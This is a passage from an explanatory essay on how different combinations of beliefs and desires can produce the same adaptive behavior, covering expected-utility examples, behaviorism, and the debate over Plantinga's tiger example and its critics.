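# Many Belief-Desire Combinations Behind the Same Adaptive Behavior

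## How beliefs and desires jointly produce behavior

Philosophers, psychologists and economists commonly explain an agent's behavior by what it believes and what it wants. A hunter runs from a tiger because he thinks it will eat him and he would rather live. Belief and desire produce the running only in combination, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other, so a hunter with a false belief and a peculiar desire might run just as fast. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who described a prehistoric hominid called Paul who flees a tiger for odd reasons. The same problem arises in decision theory, in biologists' models of how animals respond to danger, and in attempts to infer an artificial agent's goals from its behavior. It is a case of underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Here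 the evidence is behavior, and the explanations are different combinations of belief and desire.

### Belief, desire and an umbrella

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. In ordinary speech "desire" suggests a craving, but philosophers often use it for any state that moves an agent to act, including wanting to get one's taxes in on time. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) discusses an account of this kind, which defines desire by its role in producing action together with belief and leaves feelings aside. The summary on PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* page distinguishes the two by "direction of fit": beliefs have the function of fitting the world, while desires have the function of getting the world to fit them. A desire that fails to match the world is therefore unsatisfied,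 rather than false as a belief would be.

A belief-desire explanation of an action combines a belief with a desire. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Sydney walked to the fridge because Sydney thought there was beer in it and wanted one. Such explanations follow the rule that, other things being equal, someone who wants something and believes a certain act will bring it about will do that act. Similarly, a walker takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If she did not mind getting wet, her belief that it will rain would give her no reason to carry it.

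Decision theorists put numbers on both halves. Belief becomes a probability between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Desire becomes a utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An agent who follows the theory picks the act with the highest total.

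The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry applies the formula to a walk in doubtful weather. There are two possible states of the world, rain and no rain, and the walker is uncertain which will occur. The walker, whom we will call Ann, puts the chance of rain at 0.6. She assigns a utility of 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to carrying the umbrella in any weather, and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has 5, so Ann takes it. The entry then changes the utilities and keeps the probabilities. A second walker, whom we will call Ben, agrees with Ann about the weather and ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but assigns them utilities of 8, 4 and 2. For Ben, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so he leaves it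 at home.

So one belief can go with two opposite acts, and people with different beliefs can also act alike. Cleo, for example, puts the chance of rain at only 0.3, but she hates getting wet, which has a utility of −10 for her. She otherwise shares Ann's utilities. Her expected utility for leaving the umbrella is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, which is lower than for taking it, so she takes it.

| Walker | Believed chance of rain | Utility: wet | Utility: carrying umbrella | Utility: dry, hands free | EU of taking | EU of leaving |
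|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | −10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The three walkers differ in what they want, not just in the units used to measure their utilities. Utilities have no natural zero or scale, so multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of the agent's choices. Neither change affects where carrying an umbrella falls between the worst outcome and the best, which is halfway up for Ann, a third of the way up for Ben and three quarters of the way up for Cleo. Ann will therefore carry one whenever she thinks rain is more than 50 percent likely, Ben only above about 67 percent, and Cleo above 25 percent.

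A belief-desire pair is a set of beliefs and a set of desires that together produce an action or a pattern of actions. Suppose the correct probability of rain is 0.6. Then Cleo is badly wrong about the weather, but her dread of getting soaked makes up for it. Adaptive behavior is behavior that raises an organism's expected survival and reproduction. If taking the umbrella is adaptive, Cleo has a compensating pair, which is a belief-desire pair in which the desires offset an error in the beliefs so that the behavior is still adaptive.

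The formula is a theory of how agents ought to choose, and people often depart from it. Anyone who uses it to infer beliefs from choices therefore assumes that the agent chooses as she ought to. Even then, they must still untangle what the agent's beliefs and desires each contribute to her choices, a task Bradley describes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Ann and Cleo make the same choice, so the choice alone doesn't show which of them dreads the rain and which expects it.

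### Chisholm and Geach on behaviorism

Philosophers met this problem well before Plantinga, in a dispute over what words like "believe" mean. Logical behaviorists held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how they are disposed to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) entry gives the example of "Amelia is thirsty", which would mean something like "if someone offers Amelia water, she will tend to drink it". Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treated belief similarly. Ryle's gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps a coat handy and beds out more seedlings.

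In 1957 Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm each published a book with an objection to this program. *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place, 1999) reproduces Geach's passage about the gardener, in which he objects that the word "gardener" already implies something about what the man wants. A disgruntled servant who hoped to see the garden ruined could expect rain just as firmly and do none of those things. Geach adds the case of Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the marketplace at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have waited there for a threatened shower to begin, and nobody could recognize this as the behavior of a man expecting rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

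In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tries to define expectation, which he picks as the simplest case, in behavioral terms, and shows how the attempt fails. A candidate definition is that to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfill or its absence would disrupt, where "fulfill" and "disrupt" stand for something a physiologist could measure, such as reinforcement or shock. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, his bodily state is not fulfilled, so the definition has to mention whom he takes her to be. If he meets her at the station while believing that he is in the bus terminal, he may be surprised to see her, so the definition also has to mention where he thinks he is. If he does not much care about his aunt, or finds something at the station that he wants more, her absence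 may not disturb him, so the definition has to mention what he wants. Each repair brings back a belief or a desire, which the definition was supposed to eliminate.

The behavior a belief leads to depends on the person's desires and other beliefs. Place notes that knowing what people want is likewise not enough to predict what they will do without some idea of how they think they can get it.

Place did not think this was fatal to Ryle's account, because many physical properties yield a prediction only in pairs. By Ohm's law, the current in a wire depends on both voltage and resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict it, yet both are real properties of the circuit. This seems to be a good defense of the idea that beliefs and desires are dispositions. But it also implies that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behavior, just as 10 volts across 5 ohms and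 20 volts across 10 ohms both produce a current of 2 amperes. An electrician can tell the two circuits apart by connecting a resistor of known value. It is much less clear whether anything can play that role for beliefs and desires.

Functionalism is the theory of mind that grew out of this dispute. Functionalists accept the objection and define each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. On this account, believing that it will rain is roughly a state that leads a person to take an umbrella *if* that person also wants to stay dry.

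### Natural selection and belief

Plantinga took the point into biology. Natural selection works on inherited differences that affect how many descendants an organism leaves. A belief, considered only as something true or false, affects no such thing. It has to make the organism do something, such as run or eat or look after its young, and the doing is what changes its prospects. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, for whom the chief task of a nervous system is "to get the body parts where they should be". If two hominids inherit different ways of forming beliefs, and both get their body parts to the right places equally often, selection will not favor either. (Plantinga counts physical functioning as behavior in this context, so a brain that burned more energy would still be at a disadvantage.)

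Evolved beliefs need not be mostly false. True beliefs could be very effective at producing adaptive behavior, in which case selection would favor them indirectly, through that behavior. How often false beliefs would work as well is an open question.

Plantinga used this example in a larger argument that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism (the view that there is no God or anything like God) has reason to distrust all of their beliefs, including their belief in evolution and naturalism. The belief-desire pairs support only one step of that argument, the claim that adaptive behavior is poor evidence that a creature's beliefs are mostly true.

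That claim concerns what Plantinga calls cognitive faculties. A belief-forming faculty is a standing capacity, such as perception, memory or inference, that produces many beliefs, and he counts it as reliable if the great bulk of them are true. A reliable faculty can still make mistakes. Someone with excellent eyesight may take a distant stump for a bear, and if the mistake does no harm, or even some good, that is almost no evidence about how reliable eyesight is. For an unreliable faculty to be harmless, desires would have to offset its errors again and again, because most of the beliefs it produced would be false. Plantinga grants that a harmless unreliable faculty is harder to picture than a harmless false belief.

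How hard it is for desires to compensate for false beliefs depends on the kind of error. If Cleo misjudged the chance of rain in a different way each morning, she would need a different set of desires each morning to act as Ann does. But suppose she always believes rain to be half as likely as it really is. Ann, who gets the chances right, takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 50 percent. Cleo has an unusual desire that leads her to take one whenever she believes the chance is above 25 percent, so she takes it on exactly the same days as Ann without her desires having to change.

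### Three strengths of "the same behavior"

Plantinga writes that for every true adaptive belief one can easily think of a false belief that is adaptive "in the same circumstances". The strength of this claim depends on how much the circumstances include. Distinguishing its three strengths requires two more terms. A situation is a set of circumstances in which the agent has to act, and a policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it can meet.

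The weakest claim is that two belief-desire pairs produce **the same act on one occasion**, as when Ann and Cleo both pick up an umbrella this morning. Such matches are easy to invent, since for almost any belief one can make up a desire that would combine with it to produce the required act. They are also weak evidence that a false belief would do no harm, because the two pairs could produce different acts on the many other occasions in a person's life.

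A stronger claim is that the two pairs produce **the same policy in one environment**, where an environment is the range of situations an agent actually meets. If carrying an umbrella is the only decision that ever depends on rain, then Ann and the Cleo who halves every chance have the same policy. They make the same choice in any weather, and would still do so if both were given a heavier umbrella, provided the extra weight bothered them equally. Natural selection could not separate them in this environment, because it acts only through situations that organisms have actually lived through.

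Suppose Ann and Cleo each have a garden. Both want the seedlings watered, neither wants to carry a watering can needlessly, and each will water unless she thinks rain is more likely than not. On a day when the true chance of rain is 60 percent, Ann doesn't water, but Cleo, who believes the chance is 30 percent, does. Her hatred of getting wet compensated for her error about the weather before, but it has no bearing on watering seedlings, so the error now affects what she does. The example applies the Chisholm-Geach point in a new way. Because a belief has no behavior of its own, it can contribute to any number of actions, and a desire that compensates for it in one may not help in another.

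The strongest claim is that two belief-desire pairs produce the same policy in every environment, including those that neither agent will ever enter. Cleo could come closer to this by acquiring a further odd desire, about gardens, then another about laundry, and so on for everything that rain affects. In their work on state-dependent utility, a measure of desire on which the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another, decision theorists discuss whether a general recipe for such desires exists.

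If two agents did match that completely, no experiment on their behavior could tell them apart, and philosophers disagree about whether their beliefs could still differ. Mandelbaum and Ballarini distinguish representationalists, who take beliefs to be representations in the mind that cause behavior, from "superficialists", who identify beliefs with patterns of dispositions. A representationalist can say that Ann and Cleo would still believe different things about the rain, because different representations cause their behavior. A superficialist who counted only dispositions to behave would say that two agents who would act alike in every possible situation have the same beliefs.

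## Paul and the tiger

Plantinga introduced Paul in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). A hungry tiger is approaching Paul, and his best option is probably to run away. An ordinary Paul would run because he wants to live and believes the tiger will eat him. Plantinga describes four other Pauls who run for stranger reasons.

- The willing meal likes the idea of a tiger eating him. Whenever he sees one, though, he thinks that this particular tiger is unlikely to do it, so he runs off to look for a better prospect.
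- The cat lover takes the tiger for a big, friendly pussycat and wants to pet it. He is also convinced that one pets such an animal by running in the other direction.
- The dieter thinks the tiger is an illusion that keeps coming back. He hopes to keep his weight down, and has resolved to run a mile at top speed whenever the illusion appears.
- The racer believes that he is about to run a 1,600-meter race, wants to win it, and takes the tiger's appearance for the starting signal.

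All four Pauls are wrong about the tiger, but they differ in how much their desires contribute to their escape. In the Paul who wants to be eaten, a false belief and an odd desire clearly compensate for each other. His belief that the tiger is unlikely to eat him would keep a man who wanted to live standing where he was, but his desire to be eaten turns it into a reason to run. The cat lover's desire is ordinary for someone who thinks he has met a friendly cat, and it would get him killed if he didn't also have a false belief about how to pet one. The dieter and the racer also want ordinary things, but neither story settles which way they run. A mile at top speed could begin toward the tiger, so Plantinga needs a further detail, such as a racecourse that leads the other way, before their running counts as fleeing.

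All four also see well enough to form their peculiar beliefs when a tiger appears. They are wrong about what the tiger is or what it will do.

### From many pairs to weak evidence

Plantinga draws a general conclusion from Paul. It applies to creatures whose beliefs do cause their behavior, and do so because of their content, that is, because of what they are beliefs about. In steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

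1. Beliefs cause behavior only together with desires.
2. For any adaptive action, therefore, many belief-desire pairs could have produced it.
3. In many of those pairs the beliefs are false.
4. Natural selection acts on the behavior, so it does not favor the pairs with true beliefs over the others.
5. So, unless we know more about the creature, its adaptive behavior is poor evidence that its beliefs are mostly true.

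The first three steps are hard to dispute. Step 4 is true of belief-desire pairs that lead to the same behavior in every situation a creature's ancestors met, but Plantinga's story covers only one. Suppose each Paul loves his child and can see whether a tiger is caged or asleep. If nothing else in the stories changes, the five Pauls should behave roughly as follows.

| | Tiger in a cage | Tiger asleep | Tiger between Paul and his child |
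|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Paul | Stays where he is | Creeps away | Tries to reach the child or draw the tiger off |
| Willing meal | Runs off to find a better prospect | Runs off to find a better prospect | Runs off, unless he thinks this tiger might eat the child |
| Cat lover | Runs away in order to pet it | Runs away in order to pet it | Runs away, and thinks the child is in friendly company |
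| Dieter | Runs a mile | Runs a mile | Runs a mile, and sees no danger to the child |
| Racer | Runs 1,600 meters | Runs 1,600 meters | Runs the course, wherever it leads |

The odd Pauls differ from the ordinary one in every column, but only some of the differences would have mattered to natural selection. An experimenter could pick out the ordinary Paul at a zoo, though the dieter and the racer, whose distances differ by nine meters, would be harder to tell apart. Prehistoric hominids never met caged tigers, so selection could not have acted on those differences. But they presumably did encounter sleeping tigers and children in danger. A Paul who runs from a sleeping tiger may wake it, and one who abandons his child to a tiger will leave fewer descendants.

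Plantinga could repair the stories. Perhaps the dieter has resolved to run only from illusions with open eyes, and to stop exercising when his child is nearby. Plantinga could always add another repair for another situation. But as the repairs accumulate, the dieter's resolution becomes an accurate list of when tigers are dangerous. He still has a false belief about what tigers are, but he now has a good deal of correct information about when to avoid them.

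### What Plantinga concedes

In *Warrant and Proper Function*, Plantinga claimed only that any number of belief-desire systems would fit "a given bit of behavior". He went further in *Warranted Christian Belief*, his next book on the subject. There, in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga (2000) holds that many systems of mostly false beliefs would yield "the whole course of my behavior", so adaptive behavior is "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking one's beliefs mostly true.

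In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he later grants that the second of these claims is harder to picture than the first. His solution is to give Paul a single error that runs through all his beliefs, such as the idea that all the plants and animals around him are witches. Each of the tiger stories instead relies on a mistake specific to tigers.

Plantinga then puts a number on the matter. "To concede as much as possible to the opposition", he allows that if beliefs do cause adaptive behavior through their content, the probability that a creature's faculties are reliable is either about 0.9 or inscrutable, which is his word for a probability that nobody can estimate. He does not say that 0.9 is his own best guess, and he can afford to be generous because his larger argument depends mostly on something else. He thinks that if naturalism and evolution are both true, there is a probability of about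 0.7 that the content of beliefs has no effect on behavior at all, and in that case he gives reliable faculties a chance of only 0.2. Overall, then,

P(reliable faculties) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If the Paul example were dropped and the 0.9 raised to 1, the total would be 0.44, so on Plantinga's own figures the example adds very little to his case against naturalism. It is interesting for what it implies about creatures whose beliefs do guide their behavior. For them, a probability of 0.9 would make adaptive behavior quite a good sign of reliable faculties.

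Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, supports the argument as a whole but finds this part of it the most vulnerable. He points out that showing a creature could have a network of false but adaptive beliefs does not show that it is likely to. He would still put the probability of reliable faculties no higher than 0.5 in this case, partly because we can imagine far more false descriptions of things than true ones that would lead to the same adaptive behavior.

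### Counting pairs

Nunley's reason is a count of possibilities, and step 5 of Plantinga's reasoning seems to rest on a similar count. A count alone cannot yield a probability. Let T be the ordinary pair and F₁ to Fₙ the odd ones, and suppose that these are all the pairs that would make Paul run, and that each of them would certainly do so. When we see him run, the probability that he is ordinary is

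P(T | Paul runs) = P(T) / (P(T) + P(F₁) + … + P(Fₙ)),

where each term on the right is the probability, before we saw anything, that Paul had that pair. Suppose there are 99 odd pairs. If all 100 pairs were equally probable to begin with, there is only a 1 percent chance that Paul is ordinary. If the ordinary pair had a probability of 0.5 and the odd ones shared 0.01 among them, the chance is 0.5/0.51, or about 98 percent. Inventing a thousand more odd pairs makes no difference if they all have to share the same 0.01.

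The principle of indifference treats the pairs as equally probable if we have no reason to prefer one to another, but its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into a Paul who is right about the tiger and a Paul who is wrong, each gets a probability of one half. If we divide them into the ordinary Paul and Plantinga's four, the ordinary Paul gets one fifth. Fitelson and Sober (1998) remark in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, while criticizing another of his arguments, that nobody has ever formulated a consistent version of the principle.

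### Which Pauls could have evolved?

Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga's treatment of the Paul example ignores how a trait's probability of evolving depends on its availability as well as its fitness. Zebras run from lions instead of shooting them with machine guns because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Likewise, selection could have preserved a Paul who wants to be eaten only if some hominid had actually been born with his beliefs and desires. Plantinga reasons as if every conceivable variant had been available for selection. He could claim that systems of false but adaptive beliefs did exist among our ancestors, but Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think he could defend such a claim about the past.

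The willing meal's combination of belief and desire seems especially unlikely to have arisen. An ordinary hominid who acquires only the belief that tigers are unlikely to eat him sees no need to run, and one who acquires only the desire to be eaten waits for the tiger. Either change is fatal without the other, so both would have had to appear in the same individual. If each occurred independently in one birth in 100,000, they would occur together in one birth in 10 billion. The dieter and the racer avoid this difficulty because their desires are common, but they need some inherited mechanism that produces a very specific delusion at the sight of a tiger.

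In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga admitted an error in a preliminary argument that Fitelson and Sober had attacked, but defended his main argument. According to Nunley, Plantinga says he assumed only that faculties producing mostly false beliefs had a chance of being available to selection "not much lower" than that of faculties producing mostly true ones, and never that selection works on every conceivable variant. He finds this assumption natural because whenever a true belief is available to a creature, a false one is too. Plantinga replies that critics who reject such estimates should call the probability inscrutable, which suits his argument just as well.

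Hominids inherit ways of forming beliefs, not individual beliefs. So although every true belief has a false counterpart, it does not follow that a faculty that is regularly but harmlessly wrong is about as likely to arise as one that is right. The fallback claim that the probability is inscrutable is harder to refute, but it is also much weaker, because someone who cannot estimate a probability has no grounds for calling it low. Biologists also often have evidence about ancestral variation, for example from living relatives. Plantinga objects that a naturalist who uses such evidence is already trusting the faculties in question. That objection matters when people ask whether their own faculties are reliable, but it does not arise for someone studying what *Paul* believes.

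### Wings and beliefs

In *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, Boudry and Vlerick (2014) consider the path that evolution had already taken as well as the variants that existed. They respond to a later passage in which Plantinga writes that fleeing predators and finding food require devices that track the environment in some way, but "do not require true belief, or even belief at all". Boudry and Vlerick think this conflates two claims. Organisms can survive without beliefs, as bacteria do, but it does not follow that an organism that relies on beliefs to direct its actions can survive with false ones. Most organisms also live without wings, but that makes wings no less valuable to a bird whose ancestors came to depend on flight. Boudry and Vlerick call this adaptive path dependency. They argue that once a lineage relies on beliefs to direct its actions, those beliefs need to be at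 least approximately true in the situations that matter to it.

They are right about the slip, but Plantinga can answer that Paul already belongs to a lineage of this kind. All five Pauls are guided by their beliefs, four of them by false ones. Paul needs beliefs that work with his desires, just as a bird needs wings that work with its muscles, but the analogy doesn't show that those beliefs must be true.

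Boudry and Vlerick also make a more relevant argument. An early hominid who believes that a mushroom is harmless will eat it whether he is right or wrong, but if he is wrong it may kill him. The truth of a belief therefore affects how well an action turns out, even when it doesn't affect which action he takes. This argument works for a hominid who wants to stay healthy, but one who wanted to poison himself and wrongly thought the mushroom harmless would leave it alone and live. A false belief can likewise protect Paul, who wants to be eaten and would wait for hungry tigers if he could recognize them.

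True beliefs are useful, then, to creatures whose desires already point roughly toward survival, and path dependence may supply such desires. Animals presumably avoided injury and looked for food long before they had beliefs. If beliefs first arose in animals with those drives, false beliefs about predators would usually have been harmful from the start, and a desire to be eaten would have appeared only later and been dangerous. Plantinga could drop the Paul who wants to be eaten and keep the Paul who loves cats, whose desires are ordinary. But a Paul who thinks that he can touch an animal by running away from it will also have trouble catching food, and the more he tries to do, the more trouble he will have.

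### A population of different Pauls

In *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?*, Marques Segundo (2023) objects that Plantinga leaves out variation, without which there is no selection. The objection is to a later version of the argument, in which a simple, worm-like organism forms its first belief and Plantinga gives that belief a 0.5 probability of being true. Plantinga uses the same figure in *Evolution versus Naturalism* for cases where a belief's truth makes no difference to its usefulness. For 1,000 independent beliefs, each with that probability, the chance that at least three quarters are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

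Marques Segundo objects that using 0.5 begs the question. A mechanism for detecting predators is reliable if it usually produces the belief "here is a predator" when there is one and seldom produces it when there isn't. Suppose that predators are present half the time, and also half the time when the organism believes they are. The organism must then form the belief equally often whether or not there is a predator. Starting from these figures therefore assumes an unreliable mechanism rather than showing that evolution would produce one. Plantinga's own Pauls don't fit these figures well, because their strange beliefs correlate with the presence of tigers.

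Marques Segundo replaces the uniform population with one that has three kinds of belief-forming mechanism, which produce true beliefs more than 90 percent of the time, about 50 percent of the time, and less than 50 percent of the time. Plantinga shows at most that a creature with one of the worse mechanisms *could* be the fittest, not that it probably was. A color-blind animal could also be the fittest in its population, but nobody concludes from this that our ancestors probably lacked color vision. Marques Segundo compares choosing among the mechanisms to a soccer club choosing among three goalkeepers of differing reliability. A club with a superb defense might sensibly hire the middling one, but its chief executive would want to see the costs and benefits first.

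For belief-forming mechanisms, those costs and benefits belong in what biologists call an optimality model, which lists the strategies open to an organism and the constraints on them, and calculates which strategy yields the highest fitness. The sleeping tiger can serve as a simple example. Suppose that one in five of the tigers Paul meets is asleep, that running wakes one sleeper in ten, and that a tiger that wakes up catches him half the time. The racer then takes an additional 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent, risk of death at each meeting, which the ordinary Paul avoids if he can creep away without waking the tiger. Over twenty meetings, the additional risk is about 18 percent. These figures are invented, and other figures would favor the racer, for instance if a brain that could recognize tigers for what they are needed much more food.

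Marques Segundo suggests Plantinga could answer that the mechanisms have about the same practical consequences. Two of the three are unreliable, so one might then expect an unreliable one to take over. But this reasoning again depends on the number of kinds of mechanism, not on how common each one was. When variants are equally fit, chance determines which one takes over, and a standard result in population genetics is that each one's probability of doing so equals its initial share of the population. If 95 percent of early hominids had the reliable mechanism, it would have a 95 percent chance of taking over. Plantinga would also have to show that the consequences are the same, and Marques Segundo thinks it is Plantinga's job to estimate them.

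Plantinga could reply that his critics have no such model either, and that he needs only the absence of a good reason to call the probability high. According to a review of *Naturalism Defeated*, a collection of essays on the argument, the philosopher Jerry Fodor did set out a plausible history in which selection favored our minds because they produced beliefs that were by and large both adaptive and true. Plantinga responded that every attempt to explain how the content of a belief could cause behavior has failed. This response moves the argument from the 0.9 to the 0.7. It also doesn't support the examples of the four odd Pauls, because if content has no effect on behavior, Paul's belief that the tiger is a pussycat plays no part in making him run.

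## Freddy's rock and the hominid who reasons backward from experience

Each of the odd Pauls escapes one tiger. The main reply to Plantinga is that such luck cannot last, because a person keeps his false beliefs and will reason from them again where they do harm. The philosopher Evan Fales made this reply in 2002 with a story about a caveman called Freddy, which Lemos (2003) quotes in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*.

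Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he believes to be light and soft. He nearly steps on a puff adder, a venomous snake. He also believes, wrongly, that a blow from something light and soft will kill an adder, so he drops the rock on it and survives. Farther along the trail he meets an angry warthog. He still thinks the rock is light, and he believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs, so he gets up on the rock and dances as the warthog charges at him.

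Freddy always wants to live. His false belief about adders makes up for his false belief about the rock, without the help of an odd desire, so this is not quite a compensating pair. But he has the same problem as the odd Pauls, since he needs another lucky error for each new situation.

Fales concludes that "there are no effective algorithms connecting false belief to appropriate action". Valid reasoning is such a procedure for true beliefs, because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A hominid who knows that the rock is heavy can combine this with whatever else he knows about snakes, warthogs or rivers and rely on the result, but Freddy has no such guarantee. Lemos adds that conclusions drawn from false beliefs are true or false at random. This goes a little too far, because Freddy's error about the rock is stable and will lead him to the same conclusion whenever the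 same question comes up.

### Ten situations, four options

A toy calculation illustrates how fast luck runs out. A hominid has to get through ten situations, each of which offers four possible acts, only one of them right. His beliefs and desires form an arbitrary pairing, in the sense that getting one situation right makes him no more likely to get the next one right. His chance of getting all ten right is

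(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. A hominid who gets each situation right 95 percent of the time has a chance of about 60 percent. The numbers are invented, and real life is both more forgiving, since most mistakes are not fatal, and much longer than ten situations.

The multiplication is correct only if the situations are independent, and systematic errors violate that assumption. Suppose one unreliable hominid in a thousand has errors that follow a pattern and happen to cancel out in every situation. Out of a billion unreliable hominids, all million with canceling errors would get through, but only about 950 of the rest would. Variation in situations therefore eliminates arbitrary errors very well but does nothing against errors that cancel systematically. The number of unreliable hominids with such systematically canceling errors matters much more than the one-in-a-million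 figure.

Marques Segundo has a similar complaint about Plantinga's own habit of multiplying probabilities of 0.5. Ten beliefs from one faculty tend to be good or bad together, as do ten proofs by one person. A historian who ignored this and gave each of ten proofs by an obscure mathematician an even chance of being correct would put the chance that all ten are correct at about one in a thousand, and could dismiss the mathematician without reading the proofs.

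### The hominid who infers the opposite

The philosopher Stephen Law (2010), in *Plantinga's belief-cum-desire argument refuted*, turns from single beliefs to faculties. In a draft he posted on his blog before the article reached print in 2011, he grants that evolution might give someone a false belief about how to pet tigers and a desire to pet them. He then asks what desires a species would need to make *all* the beliefs from an unreliable faculty harmless.

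His main example is a hominid who reasons counter-inductively, which means that he expects the opposite of what experience suggests.

1. The hominid has seen that others who eat go on living and that those who stop eating die. He concludes that eating will probably kill him and that fasting will keep him alive.
2. He wants to die, so he eats. So far he does as well as a neighbor who reasons normally and wants to live.
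3. He has also seen that those who hunt and gather get food and that the others get none. By the same method he concludes that hunting will leave him without food and that not hunting will bring him some.
4. He still wants to die and still thinks that food will kill him, so he wants food. He therefore stays at home, and starves.

His bad record will not teach him better, because he will infer from it that his method is about to start working.

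Changing his mind about dying would not help either. A counter-inductive hominid who wanted to live, and was afraid of food, would go hunting to make sure that he never got any, and would then refuse to eat what he had caught. Each backward inference between an act and survival reverses the result. If D is +1 for a hominid who wants to live and −1 for one who wants to die, and n is the number of inferences, then he does the right thing when

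D × (−1)ⁿ = +1.

The table adds a third decision to Law's two. The hominid has noticed that early risers join the hunt and late sleepers miss it, so he expects to miss it if he gets up early.

| | Gets up early (n = 3) | Hunts (n = 2) | Eats (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to live | No | Yes | No |
| Wants to die | Yes | No | Yes |

The hominid who wants to die gets up at dawn to avoid the hunt, finds the hunters ready to leave, and declines to go with them. Neither hominid does all three things he needs to do.

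Law sees two difficulties for Plantinga. Reasoning is useful because it lets a creature deal with problems its ancestors never met, so evolution cannot supply in advance the desires that would offset every bad conclusion. Law also thinks no set of desires would offset them all, because desires that make some bad conclusions harmless will make others dangerous. A creature that reasons well needs only to desire what helps it survive and reproduce.

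### Logic, memory and perception

Law makes the same argument about other faculties, with mixed success. The fallacy of affirming the consequent is to argue from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P". One hominid reasons that if jumping out of planes is unsafe, so is jumping out of balloons, and since jumping out of balloons is unsafe, jumping out of planes must be too. Another reasons that if jumping out of planes is safe, so is jumping out with a parachute, and since jumping out with a parachute is safe, jumping out of planes must be too. If both wanted to die, the first would jump and be killed, while the second would survive because he would see no point in jumping.

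One commenter on Law's draft replied that inference to the best explanation, a very common kind of good reasoning, also has the form of affirming the consequent. A hominid affirms the consequent when he knows that a tiger would leave tracks, sees tracks and concludes that a tiger has passed. He will usually be right if little else leaves tracks like those. So a tendency to reason this way is dangerous only in a creature that doesn't consider other explanations.

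In the memory example, a hominid at first knows that eating will keep her alive and fasting will kill her, but later misremembers both facts as their opposites. A desire to die would make her eat after the change but would have made her fast before it. Law concludes that no single set of desires produces adaptive behavior with both the beliefs that go into an unreliable memory and the beliefs that come out. The argument holds for a creature that acts on its beliefs both before and after its memory corrupts them. It would fail if her desires reversed at the same moment as her beliefs, but that would take a remarkable coincidence or a second mechanism to coordinate the two changes.

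Law distinguishes random perceptual errors from systematic ones. If someone meets a tiger four times and sees nothing, then a rabbit, then a chair, then a side of beef, no desire would help them. Someone who always sees a tiger as a rabbit might survive with a strong desire to run away from rabbits.

Law doubts that this could extend to more complicated behavior, such as a team's attempt to reach food at the end of a narrow ledge with a poisonous snake on it. One hominid has to distract the snake while another crawls along the ledge and leaps over it at the right moment. Law tries to find false beliefs that would produce these movements. Perhaps the second hominid believes that a little man will give him a tickle stick if he walks carefully along a white line and jumps after fifteen seconds, and that the best way to get tickled is to eat the stick. If he longs for a tickle, he may cross the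 ledge and eat the food, but this doesn't explain why the first hominid would distract the snake. And if the team next had to bridge a precipice with a tree trunk to reach food, acting on the belief about the white line would send them all over the edge.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because Law keeps the false belief fixed while the scene changes. A systematic faculty might respond to the precipice with a new false belief, say about a little man who wants a log laid across a black stripe. But even if the hominids were wrong about men and sticks, they would need to be right about distances and timing to choose a long enough log and jump over the snake at the right moment. Law allows that such a faculty may be possible and asks those who believe in it to describe one.

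### Could any desires save him?

Taken literally, Law's claim that no set of desires could rescue an unreliable faculty is too strong. The counter-inductive hominid who wants to die would survive both of Law's situations if he also loved hunting for its own sake. He would hunt even though he expected to catch nothing, and eat his catch in the hope that it would kill him. If desires can be for acts as well as for their results, one can add a desire for the right act in any situation the hominid can recognize.

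But a love of hunting does not help him work out where to hunt. He has always seen antelope at the river, so he will look for them anywhere else. A fondness for the river would solve this until the river dried up. As with the dieter's resolution about tigers, the desires turn into a list of what to do and when, and the list is no use in a situation no ancestor ever met. Another commenter on Law's draft observed that natural selection requires no more than such a list. For example, a taste for salt and sugar helped hunter-gatherers eat well, even though it misleads people in a world of processed food. This point is fair for a few recurring needs but less convincing for reasoning, which hominids would have used mostly on problems that a list did not cover.

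The limits on what desires can do are easier to state for perception. Let B(s) be the belief that a faculty produces in situation s, and R(s) the act that the situation calls for. A fixed set of desires can produce the right act every time only if, for any two situations s and t,

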